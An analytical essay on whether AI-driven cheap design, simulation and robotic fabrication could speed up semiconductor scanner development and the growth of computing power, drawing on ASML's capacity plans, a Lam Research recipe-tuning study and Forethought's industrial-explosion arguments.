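The cheapest trials in chipmaking change only the settings on an existing tool. In 2023 Lam Research, which makes tools for etching and coating wafers, compared engineers with the algorithms of the time at choosing these settings. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the game used for the comparison. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide by choosing a *recipe*, a combination of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature. A simulator returned measurements and a picture of the hole.

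Each recipe had a simulated cost of $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch added $1,000 for running the tool. Both charges were based on real costs. Even very cheap trials couldn't make up for choosing recipes at random, because a random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target. A player choosing this way would need about 33,000 recipes on average, at a cost of more than $33 million.

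Six engineers with doctorates played, three senior ones with more than seven years' experience and three junior ones with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer met the target for $105,000. The engineers tried four recipes per batch on average, so each recipe cost about $1,250 including its share of the batch charge.

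The researchers then ran three algorithms 100 times each. Each run began with 32 random recipes and then tried one recipe at a time, at $2,000 per recipe. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers stopped the losing runs at $105,000, except for one they let continue until it met the target at $739,000.

The best results came when the engineer made the early choices, then handed the data and a narrower range of settings to an algorithm. The median cost fell to $52,000 with the best algorithm and handover point. The algorithm still wasted trials if it took over too early, while waiting too long meant spending too much on fine adjustments by the engineer that the algorithm made more cheaply.

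The algorithms lost partly because they started with no knowledge of plasma or etching, so the result doesn't show how a current AI model would do. Models trained on scientific writing already know a good deal about both. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 also chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did, although the experiments were in AI research. So the engineers' early advantage has probably shrunk.

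Later work has moved from simulated tools to real ones. In 2026, *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* described an algorithm that tuned the temperature, power and two gas flows of a machine that deposits thin films of gallium oxide. The researchers drew a general rule from the results, and a person who followed it without the algorithm came close to the algorithm's best film after 58 runs. Such knowledge also lowers the cost of later searches, much as LEAP 71's engine firings improve the software behind its next engines.

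Other researchers are trying to replace more of the physical trials. A 2026 review, *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, lists language-model agents that help design transistors, and machine-learning models trained on simulated devices and processes.

On a scanner, new settings can change focus, exposure or how the software corrects for heat. A High-NA machine costs about €96,000 a day, or €4,000 an hour, so a new €50 million module costs as much as 12,500 one-hour trials. A maker with one scanner could run hundreds of these trials while its suppliers made a new set of mirrors.

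## What more prototypes would mean for the growth of computing power

Suppose that building a second version of a light source gives ASML a better one, or a good one sooner. AI developers benefit only after ASML has built the source into scanners and chipmakers have got those scanners working and used them to make chips. These steps take years. Most of the growth in scanner capacity that ASML plans for 2027 comes from building more machines to existing designs.

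### From a better scanner to more AI chips

The first step can take years. ASML demonstrated the 1,000-watt light source in 2025, and ASML (2026) expects it to let standard EUV scanners print 330 wafers an hour in 2031, up from 230 now. A new kind of scanner takes longer. ASML released its first High-NA production scanner in full specification after working on the technology for almost ten years.

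An EUV scanner arrives more than a year after a chipmaker orders it, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Building and testing used to take about 22 weeks of that time, and ASML is trying to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks.

The chipmaker must also show that the scanner makes good chips. ASML shipped the first High-NA scanner at the end of 2023 and announced in July 2026 that Intel was using the technology in volume production of some processors. The share of working chips matched that from standard EUV scanners.

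| Step | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Working light source to faster scanner | About six years | ASML's plan |
| Order to delivery | More than a year | Reported |
| First delivery to volume production, for a new kind of scanner | About two and a half years | Reported, for High-NA |
| First delivery to volume production, for a faster version of a familiar scanner | Perhaps a few months | Assumed |
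| Blank wafer to AI chip in a data centre | Perhaps five months | Assumed |

High-NA scanners therefore start to add to the supply of AI chips about three years after ASML ships the first one. A faster version of a standard scanner could do so within a year.

As a rough calculation, suppose a scanner prints 230 wafers an hour for 70% of the year, and each finished wafer has to pass through it 20 times. The scanner can then support about 70,000 finished wafers a year. A scanner that is 30% faster can support about 21,000 more, which is about a million extra AI chips a year at 50 good chips per wafer. The figure of 230 wafers an hour comes from ASML, and the other inputs are assumptions.

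The factory gets those extra chips only if all its other tools can handle the extra wafers. AI chips also need memory, which is scarce. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (Van Gerven, 2026) reports that the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron expect the shortage to last until 2028 or even 2030. If memory is the limit, a faster scanner in a processor factory adds nothing, although one in a memory factory could help a lot.

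A better scanner can also save work elsewhere in the factory, which wafers per hour doesn't measure. ASML's customers report that High-NA can replace three EUV masks with one and cut process steps for the affected layers from about 100 to 10.

### More scanners or better ones

ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025. Its plans for standard EUV scanners have grown during 2026.

| ASML's statement | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
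|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter results | At least 60 | At least 80 | – |
| Second-quarter results (July) | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, under investigation |
| Third-quarter results (October) | No new figure | No new figure | Looking for ways to exceed 110 |

In July, ASML (2026) planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported that customers had already booked nearly all of the EUV capacity through 2027. Three months later, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply won't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers have asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030.

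None of these increases requires a new scanner design. In Benzinga's transcript, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Fouquet says ASML can reach 110 machines in its existing clean rooms. Shorter build times would provide much of the increase. A clean-room bay that finishes a scanner every 22 weeks makes 2.4 a year. Cutting the build time to 15.5 weeks would raise output by 42%, to 3.4. But two successive 30% increases compound to 69%, so ASML also needs other improvements.

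Better machines do contribute. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said on the call that the company will ship 30% more scanners in 2027 than in 2026, and that their combined wafer capacity will be about 45% higher. The average new machine must therefore be about 12% more productive. But the improvement comes from models that ASML has already developed and from ending production of an older model that prints 160 wafers an hour. A prototype that ASML starts today will not affect the 2027 figures.

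The rush to make more scanners can also make prototypes more expensive. TNW reports that ASML is reorganising its clean rooms to give all the space to production instead of research and development. A prototype that occupies a bay for a year takes up space where ASML could build about three standard scanners. At the prices given by heise online, those would sell for roughly €570 million to €670 million, more than the price of a High-NA scanner. ASML loses those sales only if suppliers could have provided the parts for the three scanners.

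High demand also makes good designs more valuable, because ASML can sell more copies of them. If output rises from 48 scanners to 110, β, the spread in profit between two designs for the same module, might roughly double. The best number of prototypes is β/c, so it rises for a module that engineers can test on a bench at another company, but it may fall for one that needs one of ASML's own bays.

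### How quickly a better scanner changes the total

Most of the scanners in use at any time are older ones, so a faster new model raises total throughput by much less than its own gain in speed. Suppose chipmakers start a year with 300 EUV scanners and install 100 more. If all 400 work at the old speed, their throughput at the end of the year is 400 units. If the 100 new ones are 30% faster, it is 300 + 130, or 430 units, which is only 7.5% higher.

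In general, the gain is the new machines' share of the fleet multiplied by how much faster they are, which here is 25% × 30% = 7.5%.

Now suppose extra prototypes make the faster design ready at the start of the year instead of four months in. In Nelson's fighter example, a third branch saved about this much time.

| When the faster design is ready | Faster scanners by year's end | Total throughput | Gain over the old design |
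|---|---|---|---|
| Not this year | 0 | 400 | – |
| After four months | 67 | 420 | 5.0% |
| At the start of the year | 100 | 430 | 7.5% |

Having the design four months earlier adds ten units, about 2.4% of the total. A fleet that grows by a third each year gains that much in about a month. The faster scanners keep their advantage for as long as they run, but those ten units become a smaller share of the total as the fleet grows, falling to about 1.2% after two more years at the same rate.

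A second branch can save more time than this when each one could easily fail. If each light source has an independent 40% chance of working and a round of prototypes takes nine months, building two per round instead of one saves 8.4 months on average. In the example above, that would bring the fleet's total throughput forward by about two months. Those two months are worth a lot of money when chips are scarce, but they wouldn't change the growth of computing power much.

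Extra prototypes matter more if they lead to a much better machine. If a second light source made new scanners 60% faster instead of 30%, the gain would be 15% by the end of the first year and would keep rising towards 60% as chipmakers replaced their old scanners.

### Upgrades reach machines already in use

ASML can spread an improvement faster by upgrading the 300 older scanners. A 10% upgrade to all of them adds 30 units, as much as making the 100 new scanners 30% faster. ASML also doesn't have to build anything large first.

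In a video on its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) says that much of its upgrade business depends on software, so upgrades take little machine time to install and raise customers' productivity at once. ASML has already raised the speed of its NXE:3800E, the current standard model, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. If ASML could speed up all 300 scanners in the example by the same 4.5%, it would add the output of about 14 machines. Evertiq reports that service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than ASML had expected, because of strong demand for productivity upgrades.

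Cheap AI design suits this work well. A new way of correcting for heat may need only software, so design is most of the cost of a new variant, and engineers can try many variants on a simulated scanner. They still need time on a real scanner to test a variant before releasing it. A mistake in an upgrade could affect every scanner that receives it, across many factories. Hardware upgrades, such as a stronger light source, spread more slowly because ASML has to make the parts and chipmakers have to stop the machines to fit them.

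Better chip designs can spread quickly too. If AI designs a chip that does 20% more computing with the same area of silicon, every wafer of that chip provides 20% more computing power. Making the chip requires new masks and several months of production, but not a new scanner. Cheap design may therefore increase computing power sooner through better chips than through better scanners, the machines that print them.

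### The case for much faster growth

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, similarly distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. AI can improve the software used to train and run AI, the technology in its chips, or the production of those chips. The software loop would probably come first, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. The production loop would probably come last and have the longest delays. The paper also describes an "AI-technology" explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving software and chip technology, without improving chip production.

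In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar explain how physical production could also speed up. At first, AI would direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better-performing workers could double physical output, better-run firms could triple it, and moving people from office jobs to manual work could double it again, for a total increase of about ten times. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots.

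The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that doubling would take around a year with abundant AI labour and current physical technology. They expect this time to shorten as production grows, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply. In the wider economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. They assume that halving the cost of making robots lets them multiply twice as fast.

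On those figures, robots would increase eightfold in the first three years, eightfold again in the next 18 months, and eightfold again in the nine months after that. Their number would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit has to stop the growth before then. Davidson and Hadshar's full range is one to five doublings for each doubling of the growth rate, which would put that point between two and ten years from the start. The learning rates come from studies of other industries. The initial doubling time of one year is an estimate, and Davidson and Hadshar call the whole paper a rough research note.

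If robots cut the cost of fabrication and testing, many more prototypes could become worth building. Few are worth building today because both steps are expensive. If two versions of a scanner module are worthwhile at today's cost, free design alone might justify a third version, but cutting the total cost by 80% would make ten versions worthwhile.

A robot workforce would also add capacity to test prototypes. Davidson and Hadshar reason that doubling the number of robots would roughly double the opportunity to gather data and run experiments. The extra prototypes could then lead to improvements in the machines that make the next robots and chips.

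Cheap manufacturing would also make a poor design less costly to replace, so n* may not rise by the full amount. But if computing power were the scarcest input to a fast-growing economy, a better scanner would be worth far more than it is now. This increase in value seems likely to be the stronger effect, at least while chips are scarce.

Others at Forethought are also optimistic. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, presents the case for self-improvement as stronger in physical industry than in software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* calls the case for acceleration "more robust than most people realise", but it assumes, without arguing, that AI will keep improving.

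*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Damon Binder, a researcher who has written a series on the industrial explosion. The person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show that such an explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The same objection applies to the six-year calculation above, which shows what would follow from a one-year doubling time but gives no reason to expect one.

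### What could slow it down

Davidson and Hadshar accept that physical delays matter. They expect some technologies to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because until then researchers will lack the equipment to run enough experiments. They also note that producing millions of humanoid robots will take years, even after someone develops a perfect one. Keil puts more weight on delays in manufacturing, and Duraisamy on delays in physical testing.

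Suppliers can delay ASML even when it has enough space and workers. James (2026), in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, reports that ASML's annual report for 2025 lists the capacity of ZEISS's semiconductor division as a limit on ASML's output. ZEISS opened the first new building at its expanded Oberkochen site four years after breaking ground. ASML will also eventually need more room of its own. According to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

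Chipmakers may also choose to grow more slowly than they could, because they remember earlier booms that ended with too many factories. Elon Musk, who plans to build a chip factory called Terafab, complains that there is "a maximum rate" at which the large chipmakers are comfortable expanding. Van Gerven notes that if Terafab goes ahead, ASML may become the bottleneck after all. During the Covid boom, ASML could meet only about half the demand for its machines.

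These limits can loosen. Between April and July, ASML raised its 2026 target from at least 60 scanners to about 65, and it was cutting build times by about 30% without a new factory. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to find such process improvements throughout industry before robots can do much of the physical work. But part of ASML's saving comes from running fewer tests on machines it already understands well, and it can't safely cut tests on a new design.

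Trammell's objection that improvements have to follow one another is harder to answer with more money. An engineer may have to build a stronger light source to discover that it overheats the mirrors, and then fit new mirrors to discover a fault in them. Building five sources at once makes it more likely that one works, but it doesn't show how the redesigned mirrors will behave. Nelson's fighter program had a similar limit, since no number of prototypes could bring its expected time below 40 months.

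Simulation is the most promising way to shorten such a sequence, because it lets engineers find some faults before they build anything. Robots can also shorten each round, but neither simulation nor robots help much with faults that appear only after a year of running.

### Three scenarios

How much AI speeds up the growth of computing power depends on which of these steps it improves. As a baseline, ASML plans to increase the speed of its new standard scanners from 230 wafers an hour in 2026 to 330 in 2031, or about 7.5% a year. If it also makes 30% more of them each year, the wafer capacity it ships will grow by about 40% a year.

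Suppose the five years are split into three 20-month rounds, each with five months of design, six of fabrication and nine of testing. Testing takes 45% of each round, in line with the 2008 estimate for scanners. Each scenario changes part of this schedule.

| Scenario | Best number of prototypes | Development time | Yearly gain in scanner speed | Yearly growth in capacity shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
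| Baseline | As now | 60 months | 7.5% | 40% |
| Only design gets cheap | Up for components, little change for modules and scanners | 45 months | 10% | 43% |
| Design and simulation improve | Usually down, but up from zero for some long shots | 30 months | 16% | 50% |
| Fabrication and testing get cheap too | Up, perhaps several times over for modules | 15 months | 33% | 74% |

In the first scenario, AI does all the design work instantly. This saves 15 months, but the capacity that ASML ships grows only slightly faster than before. Even this may be too hopeful, because engineers from different companies would still have to agree on what each part should do. Cheap design would nonetheless allow more variants of circuit boards and mirror mounts, and it could speed up software upgrades and new chips considerably.

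The second scenario adds simulation good enough to remove one of the three rounds. This saves another 15 months and makes it less useful to build several versions of the same module. Computing power therefore grows faster even though ASML builds fewer prototypes, except for designs that are unlikely to work and that only better simulation makes worth building.

In the third scenario, AI and robots also halve fabrication and testing time, so each of the two remaining rounds takes seven and a half months. ASML would probably build more scanners as well. If it doubled its output each year instead of raising it by 30%, the capacity it shipped would grow by about 167% a year. Most of that growth would come from making more machines, although better prototypes would help.

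Tests can also become cheap but still take a long time. If fabrication took half as long but testing still took nine months, two rounds would take 24 months and the capacity shipped would grow by about 56% a year. The case for building many prototypes would then be especially strong, because ASML could afford to test ten versions at once and would have to wait nine months for results however many it tested.

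ASML reports the speed of its current scanners, but its figures for later years are plans. The number of rounds, the split between design and fabrication, and the effects of AI are assumptions. Another assumption is that every new generation brings the same 43% improvement, even if it arrives after 15 months instead of 60. That gets less likely as scanners approach physical limits, so the third scenario's figure for scanner speed is the least certain. The extra capacity would also take time to reach AI developers, because the first scanners of a new generation would join a mostly older fleet.
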